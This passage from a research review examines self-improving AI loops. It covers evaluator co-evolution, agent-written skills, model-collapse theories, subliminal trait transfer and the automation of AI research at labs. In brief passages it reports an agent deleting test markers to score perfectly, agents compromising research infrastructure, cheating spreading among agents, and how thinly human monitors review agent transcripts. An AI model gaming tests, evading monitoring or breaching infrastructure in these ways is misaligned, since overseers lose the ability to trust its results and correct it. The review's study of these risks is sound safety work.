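The examples limit how much worse a replacement evaluator can be. If every measured score is within 3 points of the true one, the replacement can be at most 6 points worse than the evaluator it replaces. The comparison also uses a cautious estimate, the 5th percentile of each evaluator's plausible success rates, so a short lucky streak isn't enough for an evaluator to be chosen. An evaluator that is right on all of 5 examples gets about 61%, while one that is right on 80 of 100 gets about 73%.

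An evaluator that judges human work accurately can still overrate AI work. One reviewer that evolved without these replacements accepted AI-written papers up to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates. However, the reward doesn't depend on a paper's quality, so it may partly teach reviewers to recognize AI-written text.

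The benefit for the agents is less certain. A panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers from the best evolved writer, compared with 21.8% from a writer evolved under a fixed reviewer, but no people judged the papers. The best evolved proof writer averaged 4.33 out of 7, ahead of a human-designed system at 4.07, but the grading panel included a grader from the same search. Without that grader, the evolved writer scored 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08.

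### Skills that agents write for themselves

An agent can also extend its harness by writing skills, which are folders of instructions and sometimes scripts for a type of task. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested skills on 87 tasks with automatic checks. Skills curated by experts raised the average pass rate across 18 combinations of model and harness from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. For three combinations, they also had the agent write its own skills before a fresh copy attempted the task:

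| Agent | No skills | Its own skills | Curated skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The skills that agents wrote for themselves made their results worse. In some of the runs, Li and colleagues found that Codex and Gemini had mostly ignored the skills. In Claude Code, writing them sometimes used time the agent needed for the task. Some skills were also wrong. One told the agent to treat a 3D scan's measurements as millimetres, which made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. Li and colleagues later changed the check to accept that interpretation too.

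This doesn't explain the whole decline, since an unopened skill shouldn't do any harm. Missing runs also lowered the scores, but by at most about 3 points.

The agents wrote these skills in one go, without testing whether they helped. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests every edit, so the two results don't conflict. Newer methods let agents revise their skills, but *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) cautions that its scores aren't directly comparable with those of two earlier methods, because the tasks in SkillsBench have changed. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) says that most evidence for skills comes from tests where someone had already picked the right skill for the agent.

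Adding more skills isn't always better. Tasks with one to three curated skills gained 18 to 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10. The tasks also differ in other ways that may explain the gap, but an agent that keeps adding to its own instructions could see its gains shrink too.

### When the gains flatten

There is no standard number of rounds after which progress stops. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to run 80 rounds on SWE-bench, and its developers leave open whether its agents would have kept improving in a longer run. When the first agent made every edit, gains tapered off early. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a broader review, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) conclude that most self-improvement loops level off quickly and that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve.

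Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a Huxley-style search whose evaluator stayed fixed. Both used GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks. The fixed-evaluator search found its best agent after 429 million tokens, counting each output token as five, and nothing better in the rest of its run. The Red Queen search kept improving until 587 million. Both searches ran the programming agent at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much the model thinks before it acts. The table shows how the best agents did on 28 new tasks at different settings:

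| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

At low effort, the evolving evaluator led the fixed one by only two tasks, and each search ran only once. At high effort, the standard harness came within one task of the best evolved agent, so letting the model think longer helped almost as much as rewriting the program around it.

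Better harnesses don't always help other models, either. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%, but the best agent from the Polyglot run raised the same model's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that future agents could also rewrite their training code and update the model itself. They didn't try this because of the computing power it would need and the added complexity.

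## Do these failures share a cause?

Code-editing agents, models that vote on their own answers and image generators trained on their own pictures all feed their output back into their learning. Researchers have therefore looked for general explanations of why such loops degrade. Some describe how an error grows inside the loop, while others focus on what enters from outside or what the model knew at the start. Each explains some cases well but not others.

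### Errors that amplify themselves

In the error equation, new e = g·e + s, error grows without limit when the gain g is at least 1. Testing this explanation requires working out the gain of a real training method. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) does this for models rewarded for agreeing with their own majority vote.

Ding's simplified model has N problems with two possible answers each, A and B. On each problem, the log-odds of answering A are

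z = u + λv

Here u belongs to one problem, while all the problems share v, which could be a habit of giving short answers or of always answering 7. The number λ sets how strongly this habit affects each answer. If three samples vote, the average update pushes z by an amount proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of A. The push favors whichever answer is already ahead.

Suppose half the problems lean toward A and half toward B, so their pushes on the shared habit cancel. If every p is between 21% and 79%, a small shift toward A strengthens the first half's push toward A and weakens the second half's push toward B, so the shift grows (its gain is above 1). Outside that range, the effect reverses and the shift shrinks.

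Training also makes the model more certain of its answer to each problem, which eventually stops the growth. But each problem's own part gets only 1/N of the training, while the shared habit collects a push from every problem. A larger problem set therefore gives the habit more time to grow. Ding estimates that it takes over once the number of problems exceeds

ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln(F*/F₀))

where δ is the habit's initial size, F₀ is the push at the model's initial confidence and F* is the largest possible push. With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 900 problems if the model initially gives its preferred answer 62% of the time, and about 17,700 if it does so 75% of the time. Above 79%, a small shared habit never grows in this model.

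This explains why He and colleagues found that majority-vote training was stable on 128 problems but failed on 512, which a theory that treats each problem separately can't explain. Ding also trained a small Transformer without labels. It never collapsed when its design ruled out the shared direction, and restoring that direction brought the collapse back. The formula's predictions from the network's initial state ranked the runs by risk, but they were right no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse.

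Gain also explains the runaway memories in VisionHOPE, which stabilized when the step size was capped. It doesn't explain loops that are stable but wrong. When Yi and colleagues filtered data with a biased verifier, the gain was below 1, and the model converged to the verifier's mistake.

### Losing contact with the outside

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, argues that a loop must degenerate if its share of fresh real data, α, falls to zero. Part of the argument is the familiar loss of variety through sampling. The other part concerns drift in the model's average output:

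new mean = (1 − α) × old mean + α × true mean + noise

Real data pulls the mean back toward the truth, and this pull disappears as α approaches zero. Zenil also cites the data-processing inequality, which implies that a model trained only on its predecessor's output can't contain more information about the world than the predecessor did.

The argument assumes that the model learns by imitating a mixture of real and generated data, and that the noise stays the same size in every round. The drift does grow under those assumptions, but the claim doesn't hold in general, because the drift also depends on how fast α falls and whether the noise shrinks.

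Suppose α is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on. An error present at the start shrinks to 1/(t + 1) of its original size after t rounds, so it disappears even though α goes to zero. If α is instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the error remains forever. In general, the old error disappears only if the values of α add up to infinity. If they do and the noise shrinks fast enough, for example because the datasets grow, the loop stays stable.

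The theory explains the "replace" loops, in which nothing counteracts the sampling errors. It doesn't explain accumulation, where the error stays bounded even as the original data's share of the total shrinks toward zero. AlphaGo Zero also improved without any human games. Zenil exempts such systems because the rules of a game supply perfect answers, and argues that learned verifiers would collapse like any other model. The claim about verifiers is an argument by analogy, and it doesn't cover a verifier that stays fixed while the model trains.

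### The entropy reservoir

Chen (2025), in *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection*, treats collapse in language models, image generators and reinforcement learning as one phenomenon. In each round, the system draws m samples from the current model, mixes in a share λ from a varied source called the reservoir, and fits the next model to the mixture. The reservoir could be real data, human feedback, web search results or an even spread over all options. The main guarantee is

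entropy of the new model ≥ λ × entropy of the reservoir − fitting error

With λ = 0.1 and a reservoir of 10 bits, the guaranteed minimum is 1 bit, the entropy of a fair coin toss. So the guarantee rules out total collapse but not severe losses. Without a reservoir, the theory implies only that entropy eventually falls to about log m or below. For m = 1,000 samples, that upper bound is about 10 bits, so this result alone doesn't prove that the output becomes useless.

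The proof also assumes that the slope of the entropy function changes at a limited rate, which is not true of ordinary (Shannon) entropy. That rate grows without limit as an item's probability approaches zero, which is where rare items disappear. The minimum still holds if each model fits its mixture perfectly.

Chen tested the idea on small systems:

- An image generator trained for 60 generations on its own digits ended up producing blurs, while one with a 20% reservoir kept them recognizable. The failing generator's own training losses stayed low throughout.
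- An agent moving along a line could find a small reward peak at −2 or a larger one at 4. With almost no entropy bonus it got stuck at the small peak, and with a stronger bonus it reached the larger one.
- A small language model that sampled varied text kept some variety without real data, but its perplexity soared. Mixing in 10% from a reservoir preserved both variety and quality.

Adding variety helped in all three settings, but this doesn't show that the systems failed for the same reason. The image generator lost information it once had, whereas the agent had never found the better peak. Random behavior can help an agent explore, but a generator can't learn what a digit looks like from random pixels.

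Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong the push toward variety must be to prevent collapse in a simplified model of one problem with n possible answers. The reward favors agreement, and a second term of strength c pulls the model toward giving all answers equally often. If c is below 1/n, only collapsed states are stable. If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), the model always returns to an even spread. Between these limits, which are 0.10 and 0.28 for ten answers, the outcome depends on the starting point.

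The paper also proves that a term that treats all answers alike never changes their order, so a wrong answer that leads at the start stays in the lead. In its test on a maths benchmark, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and raised pass@32, but lowered pass@1. The bonus kept correct answers available without making the model better at choosing them.

### Sharpening what the model already knows

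Models can get better by training on their own answers, even though the data-processing inequality seems to rule this out. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) resolves this apparent conflict by distinguishing what a model contains from what it readily produces.

Suppose a model begins an answer with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. Ten equally likely endings can follow "A", but only one can follow "B". Picking the most likely token at each step produces an answer with a probability of 6%, even though the answer starting with "B" has a probability of 40%. The model can easily calculate either probability, but finding the most likely answer can require an enormous search.

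Sharpening means training a model to give the answer it already rates highest:

sharpened answer = the answer y that maximizes r(y)

The rating r comes entirely from the starting model and could be the answer's log-probability. The theory assumes that highly rated answers tend to be good. Training on the best-rated samples also requires coverage, meaning the starting model gives good answers a reasonable probability. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can avoid this requirement by deliberately exploring.

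Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model could gain this way. They define the generation-verification gap as

gap = accuracy of the answers, weighted by the model's own ratings − accuracy of all its answers

If a model is right 60% of the time and 70% of the answers it approves are right, the gap is 10 points. Training on the approved answers then improves accuracy by at least

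gap − update error

where the update error is how far the new model falls short of the filtered answers. Improvement therefore needs answers of varying quality, ratings that carry information and training that transfers the benefit.

On maths problems, the smallest models had no positive gap with nearly every checking method tested. With some methods, models pretrained with more compute had a larger gap relative to their remaining room for improvement. When models trained repeatedly on their own ratings, the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, regardless of model size. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap may last longer in newer ones.

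These accounts explain why R-Zero gained most in its first round and why self-training on fixed questions tends to level off near the starting model's pass@k. They don't explain how AlphaGo Zero improved, since it started with random play and had almost no knowledge to sharpen.

Sharpening also doesn't explain why accuracy can fall far below its starting level, because the theory keeps the ratings fixed. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes training in which the same weights write and check the answers. The reward can rise because the answers improve or because the checker becomes more lenient, and ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two. In an unprotected run, the checker began approving almost everything, and the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by about 19 points in 400 steps.

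In their review of introspection, Zhang and colleagues suggest a different condition, that fully autonomous self-improvement requires self-knowledge. They compare self-improving models to John von Neumann's self-reproducing machines, which need a description of themselves to avoid producing simpler offspring. However, they have no measure of how much self-knowledge is enough, and they allow for partial improvement with less, so existing experiments can't really test the idea.

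### Does the quality of the signal decide?

The ranking of training signals by Chen and colleagues has four levels:

1. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, don't accept false results.
2. Execution feedback, such as tests, is reliable but incomplete, since a faulty program can pass.
3. Learned judges are limited by their own competence, and the model can learn to exploit them.
4. The model's own confidence or consistency is the cheapest signal and the easiest to exploit.

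They describe the link between a signal's rank and the improvement it supports as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

More direct comparisons support the same conclusion. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) finds that some models tolerate a moderate share of wrong labels, but replacing the labels entirely with the model's own signals usually fails. Rewarding confidence led to collapse in every setting, and majority voting worked only for models specialized in maths. Chen and colleagues also describe the Mirror Loop study, in which models revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount they changed fell by 55%, but a single verification step in the third round made it rise again.

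The ranking leaves out the usefulness of the problems, which declined in the theorem-proving runs even though Lean checked every proof. Chen and colleagues add that a loop with an accurate signal can keep optimizing for a goal that is no longer worthwhile, and that nothing inside the loop would reveal this.

Lin's programming runs are a harder case, because performance collapsed even though a grader ran every program. Lin saw the same pattern in a single run of Google's Gemma 3, which peaked at 32.8% and ended at zero. A sufficiently small step along the exact gradient of a correct reward can't lower the average training reward, so the cause must be something else, such as steps that were too large, sampling noise, or differences between the training and test problems. In Song and colleagues' formula, the drop in performance would count as update error, which should be small according to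 their theory.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the narrowing range of solutions under correct rewards to overtraining. In a run on maths problems, the share of training weight going to problems the model solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Accuracy on held-out problems stopped improving early, while the range of solutions kept narrowing. This could contribute to a collapse like Lin's, but narrowing among correct solutions doesn't by itself make a model fail.

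In the gated self-play runs of Pu and colleagues, by contrast, the solver was rewarded only for agreement, yet it learned and stayed stable as long as Python removed unusable problems. The remaining problems may have suited the solver's ability. Ding's model suggests another reason, which is that a solver confident on each problem is less likely to fall into a habit shared across problems. Either way, the reliability of an agreement reward depends partly on the problems.

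### What the evidence for each remedy is

The evidence for these mechanisms varies in strength. A controlled ablation removes or changes one part of a system while keeping the rest the same, so it gives stronger evidence about the cause than observing a system that happened to be stable.

| Mechanism | What it does | Where researchers tested it | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retained data | Limits the influence of each new batch of errors | Regression; text, image and molecule generators | Proof for regression; controlled ablations elsewhere |
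| Gates | Keep unusable or wrong examples out of training | Filtered synthetic data; self-play on programs | Proof for regression; controlled ablations |
| True rewards | Stop the model from earning rewards for shared mistakes | Language models on maths and code; board games | Controlled comparisons for language models, with Lin's runs as an exception; observation in games |
| Limits on update size | Stop one step from doing great damage | VisionHOPE; learned optimizers; language models | Proof and ablation in VisionHOPE; ablation in Celo2; penalties failed in Lin's tests |
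| Early stopping and rollback | Keep a version from before the decline | Language-model self-training; VeLO | Controlled comparisons, some with few runs; observation in VeLO |
| Populations or archives | Preserve alternatives to the latest version | AlphaStar; Darwin Gödel Machine; learned optimizers | Ablations in the first two; observation in the third |
| Bonuses for variety | Keep less common answers or actions available | Majority-vote training; a simple control task | Proof for a simplified model; small controlled comparisons |

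Most of the ablations come from a single system, and a mechanism can depend on details of the training method. Hwang and Hwang found that a bonus for rare answers had to be two to three times as strong if it was added after GRPO divides by the standard deviation instead of before. Early stopping also needs a signal that comes in time, such as the learnable information gain of Wang and colleagues.

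## What does the record suggest about AI that develops AI?

AI companies now use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next models. This loop is also self-referential, but it is far larger than the ones described so far, and outsiders know much less about it.

### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warn that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code and not their value.

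The share of code written by AI doesn't show who directs the work, so in September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much AI research is done by AI. The index is one of three measurements Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

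By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, but it did none of it fully autonomously.

Since Claude supplied the ratings, the index is partly a self-assessment. The research group Epoch AI found in November 2026 that models preferred their own output to better human work. That bias affects judgments of quality, not of who did the work, so it doesn't show that 26% is too high. It is still a good reason to have people check a sample of the ratings. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the 26% itself, because a constant bias would have affected both the February figure and the current one.

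OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similar findings. By mid-August, the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed someone to step in at least once. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities.

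METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how AI affects the pace of AI development at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

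Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, is a simpler example of the loop. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions go into later prompts. AlphaEvolve sped up part of the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on.

A faster version of a calculation that gives the same results carries little risk of drift, because it lets the next model train sooner without changing what it learns. Comparing the new version with the old one could reveal a mistake. But changes to the training data, rewards or tests can alter the next model's behavior, and there is no earlier result to use as a standard for the right behavior.

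### What still comes from outside

| Part of the work | Main anchor | How the anchor can weaken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code | Tests, and failures in real use | The same model writes and reviews the code |
| Running experiments with a set goal | Measured results | Results may not carry over to larger models |
| Measuring ability | Benchmarks with known answers | The best models get nearly everything right |
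| Choosing research directions | Researchers' judgment | No quick test shows whether a choice was good |
| Supervising agents | Monitoring and human review | People can read only a tiny share of the records |
| Training on text | Human writing and feedback | Companies disclose little about the mixture |

The anchors are strongest where a computer can measure success. Anthropic asks each new model to make the same small training program run as fast as possible while still passing its correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. The program has unusual room for improvement, so real training wouldn't speed up nearly as much, but the comparison between models is sound.

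Code review is a weaker check than it used to be. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change at Anthropic. The company tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer adds something. But people wrote much of that older code. When Claude writes the code as well, author and reviewer may share blind spots, as both sides did in KataGo's self-play.

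Another experiment at Anthropic shows how a good result can fail to carry over. Claude agents worked on a problem in AI safety, which was how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a gap that they closed:

share closed = (result − weak supervisor's performance) / (strong model trained on right answers − weak supervisor's performance)

If the weak supervisor scores 60 and the strong model could reach 80, a result of 70 closes half the gap. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, and designed every experiment themselves. However, the method didn't transfer cleanly to the models that Anthropic deploys. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so in this case they could also notice the proxy gap.

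Once a model answers nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, its score can't show further improvement, and it may not show damage to abilities that the benchmark doesn't test. According to the essay, METR found that one of Anthropic's models from spring 2026 was already at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. People can write harder tests, but they have to keep doing so as models improve.

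### Who chooses what to work on?

According to Anthropic's essay, the main advantage humans still have is judgment about which problems matter and which results to trust. The company tested part of this judgment using 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Several models received the session up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, compared each suggestion with what the researcher did.

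The test deliberately selected moments when the researcher had made a mistake. In those moments, the best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, the newer model would win about 42% of comparisons overall, but the true mix is unknown. Claude was the judge, so the finding that models prefer their own output also applies here.

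Chen and colleagues divide choosing research directions into deciding which ideas deserve evaluation and then checking whether they worked. Better verifiers can help with the checking, but the decision comes first. An AI research loop could therefore evaluate every experiment correctly and still spend years on the wrong questions.

People are also the slowest part of the process, which puts pressure on this anchor. The essay refers to Amdahl's law, a formula for how much a whole process speeds up when only part of it does. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the overall speedup is

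1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole process becomes about 5.3 times faster, and the human part grows from 10% of the total time to 53%. The easiest way to go faster is then to shorten the human part. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. If a company drops the review to remove this bottleneck, it also removes an anchor, and the immediate gain in speed does not measure the errors that the review would have caught.

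Human checking is already thin in places. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for further analysis, and about 50 of the highest-priority ones, or one in 2,000 of those flagged, go to people, according to IT之家. A separate system checks actions before they happen and blocked about one in 47,000 in August. This low rate could mean that agents rarely try to do anything dangerous or that the system misses much of it.

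### How flaws could pass from model to model

A flaw in one model becomes part of the loop only if it reaches the next model. The obvious route is through visible errors in the later model's training data, such as a mistaken fact in generated text or a bad test. Developers can filter for these errors.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that one model can pass a trait to another through data that doesn't refer to the trait. For example, a teacher model given a fondness for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers acquired the same fondness. Undesirable traits passed on in the same way. The effect didn't appear when the teacher and student came from different base models.

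A simplified calculation shows why a shared base matters. Suppose the two models start with the same weights, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change Δ. On any given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how outputs respond to changes in the weights. One gradient step toward the teacher's outputs, with learning rate α and a squared-error loss, changes the student's weights by

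α × JᵀJΔ

The dot product of this step and Δ is α × |JΔ|², which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the data is about. This guarantee does not hold if the models started with different weights.

A gate that filters text can therefore remove false statements but not a trait that no sentence expresses. A company can reduce the risk of passing on such a trait by generating data with a model built on a different base model. The risk is probably greater when developers fine-tune several versions of one base model on each other's output than when they train a new model from scratch. However, the calculation covers only a small step, and the experiments don't show what happens over many generations.

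Flaws can also spread among agents that work together. Vaid (November 2026) reports that cheating on tasks spreads from agent to agent. This matters for AI research because many agents now work in parallel. In Anthropic's supervision experiment, for example, the agents shared their findings. Sharing helps spread good methods, but it could also spread bad ones if nobody checks how an agent got its result.

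The safety research organization Apollo Research found in October 2026 that a model had reasoned about how its training would shape its successors. Most of the loops in earlier sections involved no such reasoning. An image generator, for example, can't act on the fact that its pictures will train the next generator. A model that can reason about this could in principle help preserve its own traits, good or bad. The finding shows that such reasoning occurs, but not that it affects later models.

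### Does collapse imply a ceiling?

One reading of the research is that AI can't improve itself for long. Zhang and colleagues argue that current self-improvement loops level off mainly because models can't reliably evaluate their own changes. They treat model collapse as a separate obstacle that would affect even a system that understood itself perfectly.

AI companies don't meet the conditions of these results, however. The strongest collapse results concern loops with little or no outside information. Companies can run programs, buy expert-written problems, collect user feedback and keep their old data. They also change the model, which the agents that rewrite their own code could not do, so a harness that stops improving with one model can start improving again with a better one.

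METR's assessment is the best direct evidence that the acceleration of AI R&D has not hit a ceiling at its current level. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that the company withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

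Acceleration does not show that the loop is stable, either. In many of the experiments in earlier sections, performance rose quickly before it collapsed. A company's progress also comes from more computing power, new data and human ideas, any of which could hide a slow decline in the quality of what the AI contributes.

A loop with anchors won't necessarily keep improving, either. VeLO trained other models well but could not train a full copy of itself, even though its tasks gave accurate scores. Anthropic says in its essay that more computing power and data may not produce research judgment, and that chips or electricity may run short. These limits would slow a loop or cap its ability, but they wouldn't make it degrade.

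### Could ability hold steady while values drift?

A more specific worry is that companies will keep the abilities they test and lose qualities they test less well, such as honesty or respect for instructions. Anthropic raises this possibility in its essay, suggesting that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as those models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand.

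Lin offers a simple way to reason about this. Every change to a model affects many abilities at once. If developers accept a change whenever it raises one score, and accepted changes lower some other quality by μ on average, then after T changes that quality has fallen by

μ × T

If each change lowers the untested quality by μ = 0.2 points, 50 changes lower it by 10 points. This loss doesn't appear in the main score, and changes are gated only on the tested ability. In the error equation, this is a gain of 1 with fresh error μ each round.

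Lin's evidence for this is weaker than the argument. In the programming experiments, gains on the training problems didn't carry over to harder or non-English ones. That shows narrow improvement, not a steady loss elsewhere. The formula also assumes that accepted changes do harm on average. If developers were as likely to improve honesty as to damage it, the errors would partly cancel, and the typical drift would grow with the square root of T instead.

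Companies also test their models' values, though less thoroughly than their programming ability. They monitor agents and sometimes act on what they find. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of its training system, restored it with tighter restrictions, and for two weeks paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy. These steps were a kind of outside correction that a closed loop lacks, but they came after the agents had acted.

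In August, OpenAI restricted where its Astra model could run after signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Computing power used by Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of that drop. Stopping one part of a loop can therefore move the work to other models, possibly ones that people watch less closely.

Deciding when to intervene also depends on disputed measurements. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when overall progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in its study, thinks the same evidence shows that the company had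 already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Research done by AI could also make values easier to preserve. Agents that can run safety experiments may find better ways to detect drift, as Anthropic and OpenAI both hope. This would stabilize the loop only if the tests remain independent of the models being tested. The Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score on one test by deleting the markers that the test relied on, and an AI agent doing research with access to a company's evaluation code could do the same.

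### Where the comparison breaks down

Most experiments on collapse used models with a few million to a few billion weights, and each loop followed a fixed procedure. Larger models may resist some failures. R-Zero's larger models peaked later, though Lin's larger model still collapsed. More importantly, a company can stop the loop, find out what went wrong and redesign the next round. VeLO's developers did this several times during its training, which the learned optimizer could not have done alone. The small experiments therefore probably overstate how quickly a loop that people supervise would fail.

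In other respects, these experiments may understate the risk. Researchers usually let a system change one thing, such as its data or its code, and kept the tests fixed. At a company, AI can contribute to the data, the training program, the evaluations and the analysis of the results in the same round, so an error in one can hide an error in another. The experiments in which AI agents and their evaluators evolved together come closest to this, but they depended on a fixed set of examples with known answers.

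There have also been very few rounds. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research in February 2026, so AI has led a large part of the work on at most a few models. In the worked example with gains of 0.9 and 1.1, the stable and unstable loops still looked alike after three rounds. The gain of the companies' loop could be above or below 1 for any particular quality, and the published data can't show which.

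*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, concludes that the existing evidence is insufficient to forecast where automated AI research is heading, and that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It also points out that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Better data could reduce this uncertainty. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert their instructions, because benchmarks may not show whether oversight is keeping pace.
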